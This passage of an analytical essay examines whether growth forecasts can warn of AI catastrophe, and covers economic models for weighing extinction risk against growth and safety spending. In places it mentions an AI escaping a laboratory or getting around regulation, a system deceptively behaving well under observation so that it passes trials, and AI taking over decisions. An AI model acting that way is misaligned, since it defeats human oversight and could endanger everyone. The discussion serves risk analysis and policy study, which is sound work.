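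Dourado wrote about growth and did not discuss catastrophe, but some of his readers did. One accepted that regulation might rule out explosive growth, but argued that AI could keep improving inside a laboratory while regulation limited its effects elsewhere, so people would underestimate it until it escaped. The reader concluded that AI was just as likely to become dangerous as before, but less likely to disrupt the economy first. Yudkowsky has described a similar future, in which red tape keeps AI out of the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the red tape.

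This conclusion depends on AI continuing to improve while much of the economy remains closed to it. Training larger models is expensive, and AI companies that cannot sell to hospitals, builders or power companies may not be able to afford it. Dourado's bottlenecks would then slow the danger too. This effect may be weak, since AI companies have so far raised money without relying on those sectors, but investors may stop funding them if sales disappoint.

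Dourado conceded that he could be wrong. As a teenager in 1998, he watched a video stream at about one frame a second and decided that online video would never work. He maintains, though, that he would have been right to say it would add little to growth. One reader thought he had overlooked the semiconductor industry. If it grew by 30 per cent a year, it could become the main source of faster growth by about 2040, even if every sector on his list remained stagnant.

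### Does slow adoption limit harm as well?

"AI as Normal Technology," a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, draws a more hopeful conclusion from slow diffusion. If both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, whatever slows the benefits should also slow the harm.

Their reasoning is strongest for accidents. Organisations do not give a new system control over important decisions until it has worked reliably on less important ones. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. They argue that the same logic applies to an AI that takes its instructions too literally. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips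 as fast as possible and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory.

They also expect competition, with some help from regulators, to reward caution. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was careful and took the lead. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. On this view, rapid progress in the laboratory is not directly relevant to danger, because a model can't hurt anyone until it is deployed.

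If they are right, growth is a rough gauge of accidents and, less reliably, of job displacement, because all three depend on how widely firms use AI. The argument is much weaker for systems that can cause harm without wide adoption.

AI companies can use their own models for research before anyone else has access to them. They already have the engineers and computers, and they do not need to persuade any customers. A model used this way can affect how the next one is built, including how safe it is, before it spreads through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation in AI development to increase gradually, without a sudden moment at which AI takes over its own improvement. But even gradual automation could put AI in charge of important research decisions while companies in other industries are still arranging to train their staff.

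Deception would also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's test of reliability, because a system that behaved well under observation and badly afterwards would pass the early trials meant to exclude it. They treat this as an engineering problem, and argue that developers can inspect a system's internal workings, that AI can help them detect deception, and that defences elsewhere can limit the damage. These are reasons to think people can manage the risk, but they don't depend on how fast firms adopt AI.

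Attackers do not need wide adoption either, as the two accept in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. Their case for optimism about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

Automated tools can help defenders more than attackers. For years, anyone could download tools that found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders had better access to their own systems, so they could find and repair flaws first. Google has since added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the transition to be smooth, because many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have poor defences. They also estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

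Biological attacks face more obstacles, because an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from a text. Like the obstacles Dourado describes, these cannot be overcome by software alone. They are a good reason to think that harm will lag behind capability in biology, but a low growth forecast is little help in estimating how long the lag will be.

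Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. Their analysis therefore leaves out several of Kokotajlo's scenarios, including a military takeover and a cold war in which governments hoard the best systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not imply that they will stay gradual or that AI is like earlier technologies.

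### What has happened by the end of 2026

The past two years offer a partial test, because AI has improved quickly and the economic figures have hardly responded. Much of the evidence on AI's abilities comes from METR. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the "time horizons" of public models, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It is now up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months.

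The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

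Progress is also uneven. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best in fields where a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics and warned that the speedup might not extend to other work.

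Inside AI companies the effect is already large. A METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, where it examined data on models, computing power and staff and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the result. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds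 better AI, which builds better AI again.)

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might take off, breaks that loop into stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. Economists might expect a bottleneck at the second stage, because extra labour is of little use without computers to run experiments. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of the pace, driven mostly by labour, rules out the most severe version of that bottleneck. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. He considers runaway progress more likely than before but far from inevitable. Even without it, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

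Little of this is visible in the national accounts. American total factor productivity barely rose in the year to early 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the journalist Derek Thompson that GDP growth has been average and unemployment below 5 per cent. A technology can double the speed of research at a leading AI company without having a clear effect on GDP, which undermines the common argument that powerful AI must be many years away because it would otherwise have affected growth already. The gap between AI progress and economic growth may also widen, because faster research produces new models sooner but does not make hospitals or builders adopt them faster.

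However, the gap may be smaller than it looks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with a 33-hour horizon on the benchmarks would therefore manage about one hour on real tasks at OpenAI. If that is typical, AI is less useful in practice than its test scores imply, which would help explain its small economic effect. METR's study of Anthropic points the other way because it found a real acceleration inside the company, but much of its evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

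The gap does not show that the point of no return will come before growth. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted slow economic effects, as did Jones, so we cannot use low growth to decide between their views and Kokotajlo's. Not every increase in capability is dangerous, either. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

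High growth in future would be more informative about AI than low growth. Growth of 9 per cent would be strong evidence that AI had spread widely and could do most kinds of work. If growth were 2 per cent, AI might be weak, slow to spread or still confined to a few laboratories.

Growth figures can also miss benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that AI-assisted medical research might give the average person several more decades of healthy life, and that this could matter more than any effect on growth. If so, slowing AI would give up more benefits than the minister's second adviser assumes.

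### What to watch instead

Ajeya Cotra once defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, a definition Kokotajlo criticised in 2020. She now pays close attention to the speed of AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it when AI progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

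She also points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. World output would not have time to double over four years first, so Christiano's warning could not come before superintelligence. His prediction might still be technically correct if several more years passed before output doubled in a single year, but the warning would come too late to be much use. Davidson's doubts about computing power are a good reason not to plan around the naive extrapolation. Still, it shows that a growth-based warning depends on AI research not speeding up too much.

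A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures takeoff by what AI could do rather than what firms use it for. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it, with work weighted by its economic value in 2020. Kokotajlo thought the market value of the leading AI companies would also be a better guide than GDP, because investors pay today for income they expect later. Narayanan and Kapoor would track the balance between attack and defence in each field to gauge the risk of misuse, and how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks to gauge the risk of accidents. The following table shows which risk each measure is most useful for gauging.

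| Measure | Risk it says most about | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Loss of control, misuse | Models do better on checkable tasks than on real work |
| Speed of research inside AI companies | Loss of control | The companies hold the data |
| Share of cognitive work that AI could do | Displacement, loss of control | Researchers must judge tasks that nobody has automated yet |
| Balance between attack and defence | Misuse | It differs by field and has no agreed unit |
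| Use of AI in consequential tasks | Accidents, displacement | It misses attackers and use inside laboratories |
| Market value of AI companies | None directly | Share prices go through booms and busts |

Growth has one advantage over most of these measures, which is that public agencies calculate it by published methods and no AI company can withhold it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full. A government that wanted to base a policy on the speed of AI research would first need a legal right to see the data.

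## How much growth to give up, or money to spend, when catastrophe is possible

A minister who cannot rely on growth figures for a warning has to weigh economic growth that forecasters can roughly estimate against a catastrophe that may never happen. Economists have applied the method governments use for road safety and air pollution, which puts a money value on a small change in the risk of death. They use it to ask how much extinction risk people should accept in return for growth, and how much to spend on safety if companies are going to build AI anyway. The growth forecast greatly affects how much risk is worth accepting, but has very little effect on how much is worth spending. This work covers extinction through misuse or loss of control, but not the displacement of workers.

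### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by g a year but has a probability δ each year of killing everyone, and he asks how many years society should run it. He expects weak links to delay AI's gains for decades, but here he deliberately makes a generous assumption of 10 per cent growth a year.

The model needs a value for life. American agencies typically use about $10 million per life when they write safety rules. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This ratio is denoted v.

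Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by g but brings an expected loss of δ × v. It is therefore worth running as long as

v < g / δ

As people get richer, they value another year of life more highly relative to what they consume in it. This ratio, v, therefore rises while the AI runs, and society should switch the AI off when v reaches the limit.

Jones starts with logarithmic ("log") utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In that case v rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk:

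- The limit is 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, which is 4 above today's value of 6.
- To raise v by 4, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.
- At 10 per cent a year, that takes 4 / 0.10 = 40 years.
- The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.01 × 40) = 0.67, so the chance of extinction is about one in three.

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the limit falls to 5. Since v is already 6, society should never switch the AI on. Doubling the risk therefore cuts the time society should run the AI from 40 years to zero, and Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

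Lower growth has the same effect. With a 1 per cent risk and 2 per cent growth, the limit is 2 and AI is never worth running. The minister's two advisers expect even less growth, roughly 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, AI is worth running only if the yearly risk is below 0.1 / 6 per cent, or about one in 6,000. This calculation puts Hoel's argument in exact terms.

Jones's critics object to his formula because it depends only on the ratio of growth to risk. If an AI adds 2 per cent a year and carries an annual extinction risk of 0.2 per cent, the limit is 10 again. Society would run it for 200 years and face the same one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones thinks that growth and danger go together, since the AI most likely to make people much richer is also the most likely to threaten them.

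### Why infinite wealth may not be worth the gamble

Log utility places a relatively high value on growth. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It is 1 for log utility, but many economists prefer a value of about 2. With γ at 2, well-being has a ceiling, and each doubling of consumption halves the remaining distance to it. When Jones fits this version to a v of 6, the average American already has six sevenths of the most well-being that money could bring.

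If AI brings 10 per cent annual growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, society should run it for only 4.5 years when γ is 2. People end up 57 per cent richer and accept a 4 per cent chance of extinction. When γ is 3, society should stop after 2.4 years.

Jones builds a second model in which the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, the economy in this model would grow by 2 per cent a year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

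| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth would raise well-being from six sevenths of the maximum to the maximum, so it would justify a risk of up to one in seven, or 14.3 per cent, if the alternative were no growth. But ordinary growth would close part of the gap anyway, and with Jones's other assumptions this halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent.

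With γ at 2, moving from 10 per cent growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. At 10 per cent growth, raising γ from about 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk by 30 points. Once growth is very fast, the acceptable risk therefore depends less on the exact growth rate than on γ, which reflects how much people value being richer and can't be determined by forecasting AI.

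Longer lives change the answer much more than faster growth does. In the last column, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra consumption is worth less to people the more they already have, but a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, apart from the discount people apply to the distant future. People may therefore accept more risk in exchange for longer lives, as a sick patient may accept a dangerous operation. A doubling of lifespans would be unlike anything medicine has achieved, and Jones assumes it without arguing that it is likely.

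The model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much extinction risk to accept in exchange for growth. With γ at 2, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American and 13 for someone who consumes twice as much. If offered 10 per cent growth, the poorer person should accept a yearly extinction risk of 2 per cent, while the richer person should refuse even 1 per cent. People in a poor country may therefore think that a pause that seems prudent in Washington gives up too much growth, although extinction would kill people in both places.

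Jones points out that his limits may be too loose, because in his model a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk.

### How much to spend on safety

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, society can choose only whether to use AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes instead that companies will develop AI and asks what share of GDP should go to making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger will come at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, removing it entirely would be worth 5 to 10 per cent of income each year.

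In practice, spending would remove only part of the risk, so the right amount depends on the value of life, the size of the risk and how well the spending works. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe over the next decade, at most half of which spending can remove. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In the model, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

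Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The recommended share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. If the model counts one more generation, as large as the present population, the recommended share in the main case rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

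In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and put the minimum at 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He defends such large numbers by comparing them with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of them. The pandemic shows that people will give up a lot to avoid dying, but the virus was already killing people they knew, and Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount.

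The 15.8 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own valuation. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, and it removes two thirds of the danger. Jones values removing all of the danger at 0.6 years of GDP, so the benefit is only about 0.4 years. The model appears to count ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when it calculates what the spending costs.

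With the full cost included, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety in the main case, so the best amount to spend is nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the best amount under the corrected formula is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. His conclusion may still be right, but only if the risk is higher than the 1 per cent he emphasises or the spending is more effective.

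Early spending could quite plausibly be more effective than Jones's formula implies. Under the formula, the first $310 billion would remove less than 1 per cent of the removable danger. But Growiec and Prettner quote an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risk from AI in 2020. When a field is that small, the next few billion dollars may achieve much more than the formula predicts.

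A growth forecast has little effect on how much to give up or spend to avoid catastrophe. Faster growth makes the future richer and therefore a little more worth saving, but a forecast of under one per cent in ten years leaves the value of a life almost unchanged. Such a forecast would justify spending less only if it also implied a smaller risk.

### Whether time and money produce safety

Jones had to guess how well spending works, and whether slowing down helps depends on the same unknown. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling, and to delay development by no more than a year compared with full speed so that a rival cannot overtake.

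In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months, so the regulator has 30 months. Without new safety research, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If all the company's computing power goes into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the work takes about 17 months. If the research is half as productive, the work takes 34 months and the regulator has to break one of the promises.

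When safety research is just productive enough, a company that learns first and develops afterwards still faces an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Its customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The 75 per cent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But the loss to customers is expressed in a form a minister can use, and it depends little on how much AI would have added to GDP by 2034.

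### Breaking the risk into steps

Jones treats extinction as a single event with a single probability. Growiec and Prettner divide it into four steps:

- p₁ is the probability that AI able to outperform people at every economically valuable task arrives.
- p₂ is the probability that, once it arrives, it takes over the important decisions.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
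- p₄ is the probability that its goals are good at first but it cannot correct them when something later goes wrong.

The probability of doom is then

p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

For example, if p₁ and p₂ are 50 per cent and p₃ and p₄ are 30 per cent, the result is about 13 per cent. If p₁ is only 5 per cent, the result is 1.3 per cent.

If a growth forecast is low because AI will stay weak, p₁ is low. If it is low because people will keep control of the important decisions, p₂ is low, since growth explodes in this model only if AI takes over. If it is low because adoption will be slow, it implies little about any of these probabilities. The model leaves out accidents and misuse, so the true risk of catastrophe would be higher.

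Growiec and Prettner find that if γ is 2 and growth after a takeover is 30 per cent a year, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most about one in 100,000. With log utility, the limit rises to 45 per cent. Jones's figures for a γ of 2 were 5 to 7 per cent, several thousand times higher than Growiec and Prettner's limit.

Most of the gap comes from an assumption about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be barely worth living. In Jones's version, the figure is seven. At 47,000 times, people are so close to the ceiling on well-being that even enormous additional wealth adds almost nothing. Jones's figure is more believable because he fits it to the monetary values governments assign to a life.

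Using log utility, which favours growth, Growiec and Prettner also estimate that society should give up 87.5 per cent of its consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The figure is so high partly because they assume that a safe AI would keep the economy growing by 30 per cent a year indefinitely, but at 5 per cent growth it is still 71 per cent.

People may not want to pay a lot to prevent a catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they may not be around to enjoy what they save for, so they have less incentive to invest in avoiding the threat as it grows.

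### Could faster progress be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that there is often no real trade-off between growth and safety, and that faster technological progress can lower the total risk of existential catastrophe.

They begin with dangers that last as long as the world stays at a certain level of technology. Suppose people can already engineer deadly viruses but cannot yet stop them quickly, which creates a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction each year. If this period lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 10 per cent. If science moves twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5 per cent. Stopping progress would be the worst choice, because the world would face the 0.2 per cent annual risk for ever.

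The argument gets stronger as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe may therefore rise at first and then fall, as pollution has done in some rich countries. In one simulation, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

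The argument is weaker when the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than from having it. If each invention carries a one-time risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, inventing faster does not change the total risk, but stopping lowers it. Jones's models of AI treat the risk this way. They fit the case of an AI escaping during training well, but criminals' continuing access to a dangerous model is more like the case of the viruses.

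Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that all technologies speed up together and that governments respond sensibly. They give an example in which faster progress makes catastrophe certain, because only the risky technology speeds up while safety improves on a fixed schedule. That example is closer to a race between AI companies. As Jones told Gilson, each company can reason that slowing down alone would change nothing, and that it may be safer than its rivals.

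In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This is a good argument against stopping technology in general, but a poor one against slowing one dangerous technology while medicine and computer security catch up. They say explicitly that their paper does not argue against regulating how people use risky technologies.

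### When unlikely extremes decide the answer

Each calculation so far assumes one kind of catastrophe with a known probability. In "On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change" (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman studied dangers, such as climate change, that range from mild to total, when nobody has enough data to say how rare the worst outcomes are.

Suppose a disaster that costs £1 billion has a probability of one in ten, and each disaster ten times as large is a tenth as likely. The £1 billion disaster adds £100 million to the expected loss, and so does each larger one, so the total has no limit. If each larger disaster is instead a hundredth as likely, the disasters add £100 million, £10 million, £1 million and so on, and the total is about £111 million. Statisticians say the first distribution has a "fat tail".

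Weitzman argued that a short record of observations cannot rule out extreme values, so uncertainty about outcomes has fat tails. He combined this with the common assumption that losses hurt more and more, without limit, as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, and society should pay almost anything to reduce the danger. He called this result the "dismal theorem", but he did not recommend spending everything. Placing a finite value on the survival of civilisation makes the expected loss finite, but the amount worth spending then depends heavily on the value chosen.

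The economist William Nordhaus replied in "The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change" (2011) that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions. If the tail is thin enough, or if there is a limit to how bad things can get, ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works. He also pointed out that Weitzman's assumptions would oblige society to spend an unlimited sum to deflect an asteroid with even the tiniest chance of hitting the Earth, which nobody does.

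Nordhaus's reply applies to Jones's calculations because they put a limit on the loss, which keeps tiny probabilities from dominating the spending decision. If a life is worth $10 million, for example, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth one cent per person. Tiny probabilities can still dominate if the calculation includes everyone who might ever live, because that number could be enormous. Growiec discusses whether concern about extinction is then a case of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger talks people out of their money by promising a huge reward with a tiny probability.

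In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that an appeal to all future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and that democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They find that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Weitzman is still right that we can learn little about a distribution's tail from its middle. Nordhaus disputed that the choice of distribution always overrides everything else, but not that it matters.

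### Probabilities that nobody can measure

The obvious objection to all these models, and to any expected-value calculation about AI, is that the risk figures are guesses. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the probability of doom that range from zero (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to nearly 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky). *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that Jones's models assume a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people.

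Experts disagree by far more than a factor of two, and a factor of two is enough to change Jones's answer from 40 years to none. Ministers should not present 15.8 per cent of GDP, or one in 100,000, as a measured figure.

But a minister can instead work out how large the risk would have to be to justify a policy. Suppose a safety programme costs 0.1 per cent of American GDP a year for ten years, or about $850 per person in total. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth its cost if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.0085 percentage points. If it removes a tenth of the risk, the risk has to exceed about one in 1,200 to justify the spending. If it removes only a hundredth, the risk has to exceed about one in 120.

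The minister can use these numbers without knowing whether the risk is 2 per cent or 20 per cent. Someone confident that it is below one in 1,200 can still reject the programme, but that is also a guess, and a fairly bold one. Evidence about how well the programme works is easier to get, because researchers can at least test whether a safety method catches the faults it is meant to.

The growth forecast matters again when the decision is whether to stop AI altogether. By Jones's rule, a country that expects AI to add 10 per cent a year should stop if the yearly risk is above about one in 60, while a country that expects 0.1 per cent should stop if the risk is above one in 6,000. Both figures assume that stopping removes the whole risk.

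## Whether waiting teaches enough to be worth it

A government could use those limits more confidently if it first knew how large the real risk is, and it might learn that by waiting. Growth forecasts can be used to estimate roughly what waiting would cost, but not how much anyone would learn in the meantime. If AI adds 0.1 per cent a year to output, a country that adopts it a year late will be about 0.1 per cent poorer than it could have been. For the United States, that is about $31 billion a year. If AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year, as Goldman Sachs expects, the same delay costs about $465 billion a year while the boom lasts.

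### Steps that nobody can take back

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that waiting has extra value when an action cannot be undone and more information is expected. The French economist Claude Henry published the same result that year. This is why the forest owner in the OECD's example gained by waiting. An owner who waits can use new information or ignore it, so the prospect of getting it can only make waiting more attractive.

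A planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average therefore understates the case for waiting, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*. Arrow and Fisher's argument still allows some irreversible steps. If clearing the forest brings a large enough immediate gain, the owner should clear it rather than wait for more information.

Rules can be irreversible too, so irreversibility can favour waiting as well as acting early. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calculates when a government should adopt a rule it cannot undo.

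In Pindyck's basic model, society pays the whole cost of a permanent rule when it adopts it, while the harm from each unit of pollution drifts up and down unpredictably. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would adopt the rule as soon as the harm reached the break-even level. Pindyck finds that society should wait until the harm is higher than that by a factor of

β / (β − 1), where β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²) if the harm has no trend

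Here r is the discount rate and σ is how much the harm typically moves in a year. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and yearly movements of 20 per cent, β is 2, so society should wait until the harm is twice the break-even level. With movements of 10 per cent, it should wait only until the harm is 1.4 times the break-even level. More uncertainty means a longer wait, provided that nobody can ever repeal the rule or recover its cost.

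Many AI policies are easier to reverse than that. A government can lift a pause or drop a reporting duty, although companies will have lost time and perhaps fallen behind foreign rivals. A licensing system is harder to remove once established companies depend on it for protection. The theory therefore supports Cochrane's case for waiting when the rule is hard to repeal, but it supports acting early when the technology is hard to withdraw.

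### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same idea to a technology that can spread through every sector of the economy. It may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy or cyberattacks that stop production. They call that outcome a disaster. Each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming, whether or not anyone is using the technology. If a disaster does come, some sectors can return to the old technology and others cannot. Schools, for example, may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

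In the simplest case, where AI suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O / (ρ − g) + (D − 1) × N / (ρ − G)]

N is what the sector produces with AI and O is what it produces without, so the left side is this year's gain. On the right,

- μ is the probability that AI is the harmful kind;
- λ is the yearly chance that the harm appears, if it is;
- η is the chance that the sector then cannot switch back;
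- D is the yearly harm, as a multiple of what the sector produces with AI;
- ρ is the discount rate, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

The product of the first three factors is the chance that the sector gets trapped this year. The bracketed term is the loss to a trapped sector over all future years, which equals the old technology's output plus any harm in excess of AI's output.

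Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 per cent chance that AI is harmful. If it is, the harm takes 20 years to appear on average, half of the sectors that use AI cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage is between one and five times their output. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to adopt AI everywhere if it raises growth to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

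The harm grows with the technology, so faster growth makes distant harm count for much more. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a harm that starts at £1 a year and grows at 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of £71, or 1 / (0.04 − 0.026). If it grows at 3.8 per cent, the present value is £500. The benefits grow too, but a short delay only postpones them, whereas the harm in a trapped sector lasts for ever.

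This result requires harm that is both large and proportional to AI's productivity, as Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make clear in the published version. If a trapped sector's output were still worth more than the damage it did, faster growth could be a reason to adopt AI sooner. The effect is strongest when the growth rate is just below the discount rate. The model cannot handle growth above the discount rate, so with these numbers it cannot be applied to Korinek's 18 per cent.

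Under this condition, society should adopt AI slowly when there is little to gain and also when there is a great deal to lose, and fastest in between. Suppose AI raises growth by only 0.1 percentage points, to 2.1 per cent, which is close to the forecast the minister's advisers share. With the other numbers unchanged, full adoption should take about 65 years, longer than in either of Acemoglu and Lensman's cases, because AI would need decades to improve on the old technology by enough to justify even a small risk. At 3 per cent growth, full adoption should take about 41 years.

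This supports the adviser who favours caution, but only under an assumption his colleague would reject. In the model, AI can do harm worth five times a sector's output, however little it adds to growth. If a weak AI could do only slight harm, there would be less reason to hold it back.

Companies will tend to adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a social media platform can profit from disinformation that could ruin a democracy. A different tax for each sector would correct this, but a government would need very detailed knowledge to set the taxes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a cruder rule can also help, in which the government keeps AI out of the most dangerous sectors until it is more confident that AI is safe, and lets companies in other sectors choose when to adopt it.

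### Harms that appear only in use

All of this assumes that knowledge comes with time, which Gans (2024) calls "lab learning". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans asks what happens if people can discover AI's harms only by using it.

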